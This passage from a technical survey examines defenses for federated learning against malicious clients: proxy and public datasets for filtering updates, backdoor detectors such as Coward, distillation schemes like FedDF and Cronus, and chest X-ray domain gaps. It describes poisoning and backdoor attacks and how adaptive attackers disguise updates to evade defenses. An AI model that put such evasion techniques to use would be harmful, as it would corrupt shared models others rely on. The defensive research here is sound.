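| Loss filter, 0% | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Loss filter, 30% | 84.6 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

Without attackers, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers the angle filter's accuracy from 85.0% to 61.1%. Mai and colleagues explain that server training can bring the model to a local trap in the server's loss. There, the updates that would improve the model for the clients point away from the direction that lowers the loss on the server's data, so their cosines are negative and the filter rejects them. Only server training remains, and it keeps the model where it is.

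The model had learned from the clients before this happened, since 61% is far above the 22% that the font images give on their own. The server's own loss might not reveal the problem, because the model would fit the font images well, but a count of how many clients pass the filter could.

The trap is hard to predict from the weight. At a weight of 2, accuracy without attackers recovers to 82.9%, and for Dir(0.1) it stays above 83% at every weight. The loss filter avoids the trap because it always keeps about half of the clients, however low their scores. FLTrust has the same threshold as the angle filter, but it does not train the shared model directly on the root dataset, so the model is less likely to settle at a minimum of the server's loss.

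### What the RoFSL results leave open

Mai and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with matched data, so the effect of the domain gap alone is unknown. With 60% malicious clients, a server holding 900 CIFAR-10 photographs might have reached 70% or little more than 53%. The drop from 71.5% without attackers combines the effects of the attack, the different photographs, the missing frog class and the small sample. A run with CIFAR-10 photographs from the same nine classes would have separated the effect of the different source from that of the missing class.

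The STL-10 photographs may also have helped less than the table suggests. The loss filter's score includes a penalty for long updates, which does not depend on the server's data. An attacker that multiplies its update by five receives 25 times the penalty. Mai and colleagues did not test a filter that only drops the longest updates, so it is unclear how many malicious clients the proxy helped to identify. The penalty cannot explain the whole result, because the loss filter failed without server training. However, training on STL-10 could have made the model more stable without improving the ranking.

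None of the malicious clients adapted to the defense, for example by using STL-10 to estimate the server's gradient. Good results against sign and label flipping are weak evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who does adapt, because FLTrust with skewed root data did badly under an adaptive attack. The experiments also did not include backdoor attacks.

The reported figures are overall accuracies averaged over three runs, without separate results for each class. Complete failure on frogs would lower accuracy by at most ten points on a balanced test set. Without attackers, the combination lowers accuracy by only about two points, so the model probably still recognized many frogs. Under attack, overall accuracy cannot show whether the missing class made frogs an easier target.

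### When the clients' data change

A domain gap can also develop during training if the clients' data change and the server's do not. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *SLVR* with MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of digits in photographs of house numbers. They converted the SVHN images to grayscale and resized them to match MNIST. Training began with 100 MNIST clients. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 clients switched to SVHN or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. The server's public validation dataset did not change and contained only MNIST digits.

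They compared SLVR with four simpler defenses, three of which used the public data:

- Norm Bound (public data) accepts an update if it is shorter than an update computed on the public data.
- Norm Ball accepts an update if it lies within a certain distance of the one computed on the public data.
- Cosine Similarity compares a client's update with the shared model's previous update and uses the public data to set the threshold.
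- Norm Bound (adaptive) uses no public data and sets its length limit from the median length of earlier client updates.

Norm Bound (public data) and Norm Ball rejected every update from the SVHN clients because those updates were far longer than expected from the server's MNIST data. The domain gap therefore made both defenses exclude honest clients. Norm Bound (adaptive) had the same problem without using a public dataset, since updates from SVHN clients usually fell above the median. A limit based mainly on MNIST updates was enough to cause the failure, whether those updates came from the server or from other clients.

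Choi and colleagues report accuracy drops of around 30% for earlier defenses after the change from MNIST to SVHN. Part of that drop reflects a harder test, because they measured accuracy on MNIST alone before the change and on both test sets combined afterward. SVHN has 26,032 test images and MNIST has 10,000, so if they used both in full, SVHN images made up nearly three quarters of the new test. The comparison between defenses is still fair because the test changed in the same way for all of them, but the size of the drop does not measure how much accuracy a defense loses when its validation dataset is stale.

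SLVR uses the clients' private data in place of a public dataset. Each client splits its update and a few validation examples into encrypted shares and sends them to several computing parties. These parties use secure multi-party computation to test one client's model on another client's data without seeing either. SLVR scores the model by how much it improves accuracy on data from a group of other clients, after removing the most extreme results. The validation data can change as the clients change, and SLVR adapted to SVHN better than the other defenses.

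However, Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own limit on update length for these tests and describe no malicious clients. SLVR normally combines this limit with its accuracy check, and the limit might have rejected SVHN clients for the same reason the other length limits did. It is therefore unclear whether the same version of SLVR can both adapt to new data and resist an attack.

The attack experiments do not test a public proxy. Three of the defenses use "public" data, but the server's 10,000 validation examples came from the same benchmark training set as the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, with 10% malicious clients and an adaptive attack, accuracy was 12% for Norm Bound (public data), 29% for Norm Ball, 22% for Cosine Similarity and 73% for SLVR. The first three are simple rules, and they can perform this poorly even when the server's data matches the clients' data well.

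### Is representative server data realistic?

Researchers who reject server-side validation altogether often cite the difficulty of getting representative data. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, argue that a server often cannot get clean data in privacy-sensitive applications, and that any dataset it collects may not represent the variety of the clients. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, likewise call FLTrust's assumption of a representative validation dataset unrealistic.

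FLShield has clients do the validation. To avoid showing them another client's individual update, from which they might reconstruct private data, it combines several updates into each model it sends out. The validators report how each model changes the loss for every class, and the server ranks the models by their worst class. A model that ruins accuracy on frogs can therefore rank low even if it does well on everything else, as long as some honest validators have data on frogs. The server also has to filter the reports, because malicious validators can send false ones.

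SafeFL, a defense by Dou and colleagues, creates synthetic data from the shared model's training history. The server saves the models from the first 25 or 30 rounds. It adjusts 100 artificial examples and their labels until training on them for 15 steps changes an early model in nearly the same way as 15 real rounds did. Later, it uses the clients' losses on these examples to decide which updates to keep. One version keeps updates from clients whose loss is no higher than the median, and another groups clients with similar losses and keeps updates from the largest group.

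Dou and colleagues write that the synthetic examples do not need to follow the clients' distribution, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them. In their CIFAR-10 test with 30% malicious clients and an adaptive attack, the version of their method that groups losses classified 95% of clients correctly, against 70% for FLTrust. This supports their claim, but the examples come from a model that the clients trained, so they contain information about the clients' task that a downloaded dataset may lack.

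Public data answer the part of Kabir and colleagues' objection that concerns access, and the RoFSL results show that poorly matched data can sometimes help. But the same STL-10 photographs made the defense worse when the server used them only to filter updates from a population with 30% malicious clients. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that only representative data can help, though it is a good reason not to trust a proxy's scores without further safeguards.

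Among the alternatives, SafeFL assumes that most clients are honest when it collects the early models, and SLVR needs an honest majority in each group of validating clients. SLVR is also slow. Its accuracy check took about 58 minutes in a benchmark on one laptop with 20 clients, a network with 11 million parameters and simulated Internet delays. When most clients may be malicious, the server cannot rely on them to validate one another, so even an imperfect proxy may be useful. The best evidence for this is RoFSL's results with 60% malicious clients, though they cover only simple attacks.

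### Unrelated data as a test for backdoors

A server can also use data unrelated to the clients' task. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses such out-of-distribution data to find clients that plant backdoors. Because these images have no correct label in the task, the server tests whether a client's model retains something the server trained into it, rather than whether it classifies the images correctly.

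*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server trains the shared model to give random class labels to a set of unrelated images before sending it out. According to the paper, honest clients' training tends to erase these associations, but a malicious client that plants a backdoor tends to preserve the association with its own target class, because a later backdoor can maintain an earlier one with the same target. The server therefore checks what share of the random labels in each class each returned model still reproduces, and flags the client if the share in any class is too high.

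This avoids the need for a close match, but unfamiliar images can still distort the test results. Neural networks often make confident predictions on images unlike any in their training data, and they may assign many of those images to one class. Suppose an honest client's model labels 90% of the unrelated images as dogs. If the server assigned the labels at random, the model will also get about 90% of the images labeled "dog" right. Its overall accuracy may be only about 10%, as expected from guessing, but the high score for dogs makes the client look malicious. Li and colleagues give examples of honest clients' models that had high scores for some classes even when the server had not taught the model any random labels.

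Li and colleagues propose Coward, which reverses the test. The server trains the model to assign a fixed class to each kind of unrelated image, and to switch to a chosen class when a small trigger, called a watermark, is present. They found that planting a new backdoor tends to weaken an earlier, different one, so a malicious client is likely to damage the watermark, while an honest client is more likely to preserve it. A high score now suggests that a client is honest, so a model that happens to favor the watermark's class no longer causes a false alarm. The same bias could hide a malicious client by making a damaged watermark look intact. Coward reduces this risk by testing how the model responds to the trigger, not just how it classifies the unrelated images.

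Unrelated data can help against triggered backdoors, which clean matched data may miss, but offers little protection against other attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Dou and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator classified every client correctly when malicious clients each planted part of a backdoor. Under an untargeted adaptive attack, it classified only 71% correctly, and the final model's accuracy was 48%.

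## Public unlabeled data in FedMD, FedDF and related schemes

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of teacher models on public inputs. Here, the teachers are the clients' models. Distillation doesn't need correct labels, so a public dataset that is useless for scoring clients may still work well for distillation. FedMD and FedDF differ in what the clients send and where the distillation takes place.

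### FedMD: clients learn from the average prediction

Li and Wang (2019) proposed *FedMD* so that organizations that each design their own model could use federated learning. Hospitals, for instance, may need different models and may not want to reveal how theirs work. FedAvg cannot average the parameters of networks with different layers, but networks that sort inputs into the same classes produce outputs of the same form. FedMD therefore has clients exchange their models' outputs on a public dataset that they all hold.

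Before the first round, each client trains its model on the labeled public dataset until it stops improving, and then on its own data. Each round has five steps:

1. Every client computes its model's class scores on the public examples and sends them to the server. The scores are logits, the numbers a classifier produces before it converts them into probabilities.
2. The server averages the scores of the $m$ clients for each public example $x$:
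$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$
3. The clients download the averages.
4. Each client trains its model to produce the average scores on the public examples.
5. Each client trains for a few more passes over its own data.

In FedMD, the server picks 5,000 public examples at random each round to limit communication. FedMD never creates a shared model, so each client ends up with an improved version of its own model. The public labels are used only in the initial training.

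Li and Wang tested FedMD with ten clients, each using a different convolutional network. One experiment used MNIST digits as public data and handwritten letters from FEMNIST as private data. The other used CIFAR-10 photographs as public data and CIFAR-100 photographs as private data. The private datasets were tiny, with three examples per class when the clients were IID. On average, collaboration improved test accuracy by 20% over training alone, and most models came within a few percent of the accuracy they would have reached by training on all the clients' private data.

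Digits can help a model read letters. For example, a client's model might give a handwritten 6 a higher score for "b" than for "a", because 6 and b both have a loop below a tall stroke. Another client with few examples of "b" can learn from that score. In the hardest CIFAR test, each client had photographs of only one kind of animal or object from each broad group. A client whose only large carnivores were wolves also had to recognize lions as large carnivores, and could learn this only from the other clients' scores on CIFAR-10 photographs.

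The FedMD experiments had no malicious clients. The server gave every client the same weight, except in the CIFAR tests, where Li and Wang slightly reduced the weight of two weaker models.

### FedDF: the server averages, then distills

FedDF keeps a shared model and moves the distillation to the server. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, designed it to combine client models better than plain averaging does. One round works as follows:

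1. The server sends the shared model to a random selection of clients, which train it on their own data and return the resulting models.
2. The server averages the parameters of these models, weighted by the size of each client's dataset. FedAvg would stop here.
3. The server draws a batch of 128 unlabeled public inputs, runs every client's model on them and averages the logits for each input.
4. It adjusts the averaged model so that its predictions move closer to the clients' combined predictions, then repeats steps 3 and 4 with new batches.
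5. The result becomes the shared model for the next round.

For a public input $x$, the loss in step 4 is

$$\text{KL}\!\left(\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(w_i,x)\Big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f(w,x)\big)\right),$$

where $m$ is now the number of clients selected for the round, $f(w_i,x)$ gives the logits of client $i$'s model, $w$ is the server's model, and $\sigma$ converts logits into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If clients use several network designs, the server keeps one shared model for each design. It averages parameters only among models of the same design but distills from all of them.

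FedDF did much better than FedAvg when the clients were highly non-IID. In one CIFAR-10 test with 20 clients and very uneven class distributions (Dir(0.1)), FedAvg took 325 rounds to reach 75% accuracy and FedDF took 39. In another test, accuracy after 100 rounds was 62.2% for FedAvg and 71.4% for FedDF. Part of that difference came from batch normalization, which works poorly with non-IID clients. When Lin and colleagues replaced it in FedAvg, accuracy rose to 68.4%.

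The table lists the main dataset pairs for both schemes.

| Scheme | Clients' data | Data for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| FedMD | FEMNIST letters | MNIST digits |
| FedMD | CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| FedDF | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs |
| FedDF | CIFAR-100 photographs | ImageNet or STL-10 photographs |
| FedDF | ImageNet photographs | STL-10 photographs |
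| FedDF | Half of a news or movie-review dataset | The other half |

The text experiments in the last row use matched data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same collection of tiny web images, and MNIST and FEMNIST both come from handwriting collected by a US standards agency, so these pairs have a wide label gap but a narrow domain gap. The pairs with ImageNet and STL-10 are better tests of a domain gap, though both datasets in each pair are still photographs.

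### Which public images work

Lin and colleagues compared several sources of distillation data for clients with CIFAR photographs. CIFAR, ImageNet and STL-10 images all gave similar results, as did artificial images from a pretrained generator. Random noise made the shared model much worse. They did not test much between ordinary photographs and noise, and a public dataset for a specialized task might well fall in that range.

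In some tests of FedDF with CIFAR-100 clients, Lin and colleagues removed every ImageNet class whose name was a synonym, subtype or broader category of a CIFAR-100 class. The server then had no photographs labeled with any of the clients' classes, so LFR or SmartFL would have had nothing to score, but FedDF still worked. The number of classes in the public data generally made little difference, although results were best when it was similar to the number in the clients' data.

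The number of classes seemed to matter more in another test, where the clients had ImageNet photographs and the server had STL-10. The student's accuracy was about 6% below its teacher's (the combined client models), while the difference was negligible with CIFAR-10 clients and CIFAR-100 as the public data. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger difference to ImageNet having many more classes than STL-10. They use the number of classes only as a stand-in for the shift between the datasets' distributions, since FedDF ignores the labels.

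### Why a domain gap still matters

The method behind the Ben-David bound also explains why distillation tolerates a label gap. Let $t$ be the teacher and $s$ the student. If the student misclassifies one of the clients' inputs, either the teacher misclassifies it too or the two models disagree. The student's error on client data is therefore at most the teacher's error plus the rate at which they disagree on client inputs. The server can measure their disagreement only on proxy inputs, and switching from one set of inputs to the other adds at most half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. With $\text{dis}_Q(s,t)$ for the disagreement rate on the proxy, and a set $\mathcal H$ that contains both models,

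$$e_P(s) \le e_P(t) + \text{dis}_Q(s,t) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q).$$

The term $\lambda$ from the earlier bound does not appear here, because this argument does not use the proxy's labels. In the example of greenhouses and warehouses, $\lambda$ was 1 and the proxy reversed the clients' scores. The same photographs would work well for distillation, because the two regions' roofs look alike and the student would copy the clients' models' predictions for them.

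The public inputs still differ from the clients' inputs, so a student that matches its teacher on bright pet photographs may behave differently on dark ones. A missing class can also cause a domain gap. If the public dataset contains no frogs or similar animals, distillation does not directly control the student's predictions for frogs. FedDF limits this problem by starting the student from the average of the client models, which have already learned from the clients' frog photographs.

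Lin and colleagues also use domain adaptation theory, but they use it to bound the teacher's error in terms of the distance between each client's data and the pooled data. The public dataset does not appear in their theorem, so their claim that FedDF works with many kinds of public data rests on their experiments.

### Passing on opinions without checking them

The first term of the bound is the teacher's error on the clients' task, which malicious clients can increase. Training the student to agree with the teacher on every unlabeled public input gives the server no information about that error. With a labeled proxy, the server could estimate the error, though domain and label gaps might distort the estimate.

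Suppose a public photograph shows a truck. Six of ten clients are malicious and put all their probability on "car", while the four honest ones put 90% on "truck" and 10% on "car". The average is 64% for "car" and 36% for "truck", so the student learns the wrong answer. If the server had the label "truck", it would see a low loss for the four honest clients and a very high loss for the six malicious ones. The label is evidence that did not come from the clients, and without it the server has only their predictions. This is why Yueqi Xie and colleagues left the unlabeled version of SmartFL out of their poisoning tests.

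FedDF's experiments included an independent check, but it used a different dataset. Lin and colleagues set aside 10% of the CIFAR training data as a labeled validation set, which the server used to decide when to stop distilling. With VGG-9, a network without normalization layers, the server also used this set to drop any client model that did no better than guessing. This rule raised FedAvg's accuracy after 100 rounds from 7.5% to 78.3%, and FedDF reached 80.4% with the same rule. All the clients in this test were honest, but some of their models had failed in training.

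The server had 5,000 labeled examples of matched data, while FLTrust needs about 100. A server with only a public proxy would need another way to detect broken models. The rule would also not stop a malicious client whose model was harmful but still better than guessing.

Averaging logits also lets a single client outweigh the others, because logits have no upper limit. In an example with ten clients and two classes, nine honest models give the correct class a logit 4 higher than the wrong one, and one malicious model gives the wrong class a logit 100 higher. The average then favors the wrong class by 6.4, giving it a probability of 99.8%. Averaging probabilities instead would leave the correct class with about 88%. Both FedMD and FedDF average logits, so one client could dominate the teacher in either scheme unless the server limited the scores. In FedDF, a malicious client can also damage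 the averaged parameters from which distillation starts.

### Cronus: a robust average of predictions

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) adapted the exchange of predictions to resist poisoning. Clients first train alone. In each later round, they send the server their predicted probabilities on an unlabeled public dataset. The server computes a robust average of these predictions and returns it, and each client trains on its private data and the public data, with the averaged predictions as the public labels. As in FedMD, the clients keep their own models.

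For each public example, the server has one prediction vector per client. It finds the direction in which these vectors vary the most, discards the clients farthest from the average along that direction, and repeats this with the remaining clients. The idea is that malicious clients must push the average in the same direction to move it much, which increases the variation along that direction.

Robust averaging suits predictions better than parameters because it works best with short vectors. A prediction for CIFAR-10 has ten numbers, while a network may have millions of parameters. According to Chang and colleagues, averaging parameters this way would need 120,000 to about a million times as many clients as averaging predictions to give the same theoretical guarantee.

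The tests of Cronus used 16 to 32 honest clients and one fewer malicious client than honest clients. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks.

| Dataset | Client alone | FedAvg, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.5 | 95.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| MNIST | 92.8 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
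| Purchase | 76.3 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The attacks lowered Cronus's accuracy by about two points at most, whereas a single malicious client reduced FedAvg to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. But without attackers, Cronus was eight points less accurate than FedAvg on that task, though honest clients would still do much better with it than by training alone. Lin and colleagues cite Cronus's lower accuracy without attackers as one reason for leaving it out of their comparison.

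The public dataset in each experiment was 10,000 examples from the same benchmark as the clients' data, so these results do not test a public proxy. Cronus also relies on an honest majority. Its robust average uses the public examples only to compare clients, and it can discard honest outliers, just as rules that compare updates can. If only one client has learned to recognize frogs, the server may discard that client's correct answer on a public photograph of a frog.

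### Attacks designed for shared predictions

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) examines how much damage malicious clients can do through their predictions alone. It studies a basic scheme called FedDistill. The server sends a shared model to the clients, who train it on their own data and return only class probabilities for unlabeled public inputs. The server averages these probabilities and trains a new shared model on them.

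A share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. If $Y_H$ is the average honest prediction for an input and $Y_B$ the average malicious one, the server trains on

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)Y_H + \alpha Y_B.$$

Probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so two predictions can be at most $\sqrt2$ apart. That distance occurs when each puts all its probability on a different class. Roux and colleagues show that the attack changes the server's gradient by at most

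$$C\alpha\,\|Y_H-Y_B\| \le \sqrt2\,C\alpha,$$

where $C$ depends on the server's model and the public inputs but not on the predictions. In FedAvg, by contrast, a client can send parameters of any size.

Simple attacks were much less effective against FedDistill. On CINIC-10, a larger image dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, FedAvg collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise as parameters. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% of the clients gave random labels. The attacks differ, so these figures do not directly compare the two schemes, but they are consistent with the theory.

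Even with limited influence, a malicious minority can decide the top answer on any input about which the honest clients are moderately unsure. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and put all their probability on one wrong class, which the honest clients consider very unlikely. That class then gets about 45% of the average. If the honest clients give the correct class an average probability of $p$, it gets $0.55p$, which is less than 45% when $p$ is below about 0.82.

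This suggests that a domain gap could help an attacker. If honest models assign the correct class a probability of 90% on familiar photographs but only 60% on the proxy, the correct class's share of the average falls from 49.5% to 33%, and the wrong class wins. Roux and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks that differ in how malicious clients choose the wrong class. In one, they choose the class that honest clients consider least likely. In the other, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a ship. Both attacks assume that malicious clients see the honest predictions before sending their own. The second also uses a pretrained model to measure similarity between classes, which the researchers describe as unrealistic in practice but useful for finding out how strong such an attack could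 be.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of four ways to combine predictions when nine of 20 clients are malicious. The geometric median is the one from RoFSL, applied here to predictions. ExpGuard is the defense that Roux and colleagues propose.

| Clients' data and attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random class | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
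| CIFAR-10, least likely class | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, least similar class | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| CINIC-10, random class | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| CINIC-10, least likely class | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| CINIC-10, least similar class | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

Without attackers, accuracy was 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 80.2% on CINIC-10. In all three attacks, the malicious clients agree on the same wrong class for each image. Choosing the least similar class does more damage than choosing at random, probably because it tends to give all ships the same wrong label, which is a pattern that a network could learn. Random choices form no such pattern.

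Cronus's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13 points lower under the strongest attack than without one. Cronus and the geometric median both evaluate the predictions for each public example separately. ExpGuard instead gives each client an outlier score based on the whole public dataset and multiplies the client's weight by $e^{-\text{score}}$. The weights carry over from one round to the next, so a client that is often an outlier gradually loses influence.

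Malicious clients can respond by disguising their attacks with honest clients' predictions. For each public input, they look at those predictions and all send the one that does the most harm. On CIFAR-100, disguising the attack that uses the least similar class lowered ExpGuard's accuracy from 62.1% to 46.4%, compared with 66.8% without attackers. The plain average did slightly better than ExpGuard against these disguised attacks.

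Correct labels would probably make this disguise less effective. Each copied prediction looks normal on its own because an honest client made it, but a client that sends the most harmful honest prediction for every input would have an unusually high average loss on correctly labeled examples. Without labels, the server in FedDistill can only compare a client's predictions with those of other clients, and the disguised predictions are within that range.

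The experiments used only IID clients, which are the easier case for a defense. Roux and colleagues also held out 5% of the benchmark's training data as a validation set to decide when to stop training. As in FedDF, part of the system therefore had labeled, matched data that a server with only public data would not have.

None of the experiments with FedMD, FedDF, Cronus or FedDistill tested backdoors. Schemes that share only predictions may resist backdoors better, because clients can't directly pass on their response to a trigger that never appears in the public data. That protection would disappear if someone added the trigger to the public dataset, and it would not apply to FedDF, whose clients also send parameters.

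### The same public dataset in two schemes

Roux and colleagues used a different kind of public dataset for each task. For CIFAR-10, they used 100,000 unlabeled photographs from STL-10, a public proxy in the strict sense. For CINIC-10, they used 90,000 photographs from its own validation set. For Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs, they used a million images from the same dataset.

Under the strongest attack, the plain average lost 19 points on CIFAR-10, where the public data came from STL-10, and 34 points on CINIC-10, where the public data matched. If the domain gap made the attack more damaging, the loss should have been larger on CIFAR-10. But the tasks differ in difficulty, and Roux and colleagues did not run CIFAR-10 with matched public data, so the effect of using STL-10 is unknown.

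They tried several public datasets only for CIFAR-100. Neither ImageNet photographs, reduced to the size of CIFAR images, nor a set of 30,000 additional CIFAR-100 images from Kaggle gave good accuracy. They suspected a domain gap but reported no figures. The smaller of the two datasets may also have had too few images. They ultimately used the CIFAR-100 training photographs as both the public and the private data, which they acknowledge is not realistic.

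FedDF had used ImageNet successfully for CIFAR-100 clients, reaching 47.4% accuracy with moderately non-IID clients, compared with 42.5% for the better version of FedAvg. One explanation is that Roux and colleagues used a much larger network, which reached 66.8% with the CIFAR-100 photographs, so a result that was good for FedDF might have been a failure for them.

The starting point of the distillation probably matters too. FedDF starts each round from the average of the client models, which already contains what the clients learned from their own photographs, so the public images only have to improve that average. FedDistill's server starts each round with a new, untrained network that learns everything from predictions on the public images. An experiment by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. When they started distillation from the previous round's shared model instead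 of the averaged client models, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.1%, and from 71.8% to 62.9% when the classes were distributed more unevenly.

A server can tolerate a wider domain gap between the public data and the clients' data if it also receives the clients' parameters. But in FedAvg, sharing parameters also lets a single client do unlimited damage. Sharing only predictions limits that damage but makes the public dataset more important.

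### How much public data is enough

FedDF needs few public images. With CIFAR-100 clients, it gave a reasonably good result using 1% of the ImageNet photographs, which Lin and colleagues put at about 48% of the size of one client's training set, or roughly 1,100 images. About 100 distillation steps were enough, so the server does little extra work.

In Cronus, reducing the number of public examples in each round from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered accuracy only from 89.6% to 88.4%. This is limited evidence that a small public dataset is enough, because each round drew a new random sample from the same 10,000 examples, so over many rounds the clients would still see nearly all of them. The same limitation applies to FedMD's samples of 5,000.

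A small public set can seriously hurt performance on other tasks. In a September 2025 experiment on Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, increasing the public set from 500 to 2,000 examples added about 17 points. In *Whom to Trust?*, by contrast, a much smaller public set did almost as well. The number of public examples that is enough for one task and scheme is therefore a poor guide to how many another will need.

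A larger public set mainly helps the student match the teacher on inputs similar to those in the set. As with root data, it does not narrow a domain gap.

### What predictions reveal about clients

A client's predictions on public data can expose its private records, even though the public data themselves do not. A model tends to be more confident about examples it trained on, and some of that difference can show up in its predictions on other inputs. Chang and colleagues measured the leak with a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a client's training data. They gave the attacker half of the client's training records to learn from and tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

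| Dataset | Attack on FedAvg parameters | Attack on Cronus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| SVHN | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 57.0% |

Sharing predictions instead of parameters removed most, but not all, of the leak. The experiment had only four clients and used matched public data, so the figures might differ with a proxy dataset. Work published in February 2025 also reports that predictions on public data can leak client information.

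The server usually chooses the public dataset, which gives it another way to learn about clients. It could insert a record that it suspects a hospital holds, then see how confidently the hospital's model classifies it. Clients can reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed public dataset in advance or by adding noise to their predictions, though noise would also make them less useful to the student. FedDF offers no such protection, because its clients send their full models to the server, as in FedAvg.

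## Medicine: many public datasets, few close matches

Hospitals can rarely pool their patients' data, so they are natural clients for federated learning, but for the same reason a server has difficulty collecting clean medical data. Still, hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays are public, with labels for common findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Far less is public for rare diseases, hospital records and laboratory results. A medical proxy is therefore most likely to work for chest X-rays, and several teams have measured how well models trained at one hospital work on another's images.

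### Four chest X-ray collections

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compare the four collections that researchers use most.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | Software |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | Software |
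| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | Same software as CheXpert |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain | 160,868 | Software, with 27% reviewed by hand |

The software that extracts labels from the radiologists' written reports makes mistakes. In one MIMIC-CXR case, the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labeled the image as pneumonia. CheXpert labels doubtful findings "uncertain", while ChestX-ray14 often labels them as present or absent. Researchers also choose how to handle the uncertain labels, so two servers that download the same dataset can end up with different labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), for example, counts CheXpert's uncertain findings as negative.

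The patients differ too. MIMIC-CXR has many intensive care patients, whose tubes and drains are visible in the images. A model can learn to associate a drain with a disease without recognizing the disease. Bedridden patients are usually X-rayed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than in the back-to-front view normally used for patients who can stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore this difference in view, and the model did better on images from another hospital.

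Scanners and image processing also leave traces. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify an image's source, and it was correct for 98.5% of images on average. The classifier test for a domain gap would therefore give almost any two of these collections a score near its maximum, so it is useless for choosing among them.

### Cross-hospital tests from the server's side

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested them on new images from the same two sources and on 3,807 images from a network of Indiana hospitals. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

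| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

Studies like this one usually compare figures within a row to see how much a model's score drops at a new hospital. A server has one proxy and several clients' models, so it would compare figures within a column. With NIH images as the proxy, an honest Mount Sinai model scores 3.3 points below the NIH model. With Mount Sinai images as the proxy, the NIH model scores 10.7 points below the Mount Sinai model. In both cases, a server that discards the lowest-scoring client would remove an honest hospital, unless a malicious client scored lower.

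Indiana's images come from neither hospital, and the two models' scores on them are closer together. But only 39 of these images show pneumonia, so each score is uncertain by about eight points either way. The problem is probably smaller in a federation than in the table, because Zech and colleagues trained each network separately and to completion. Clients that start each round from the same shared model would differ less.

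Combining several public datasets may make a proxy more representative, but it can also let a model score well by recognizing which dataset an image came from. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 93.1% on the two hospitals' pooled test images, but only 73.3% and 80.5% on each hospital's images separately. The pooled AUC was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 86.1%, and a network can tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly. When both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases in training, the network lost the advantage it had shown on pooled images but not on images from Indiana. A server that pools public datasets should likewise make the share of positive cases the same in each.

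Disease frequency affects loss tests even more directly. Suppose two hospitals' models each give every patient the same chance of pneumonia, equal to the rate among that hospital's own patients. If the rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, the models' average cross-entropy losses on NIH images are 0.43 and 0.07. A malicious hospital could send a model that gives every patient a 1% chance, which would also have a loss of 0.07 and would never raise an alarm. Trained models have this problem too. In a plot of actual against predicted risk, where a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1, the Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 on NIH images.

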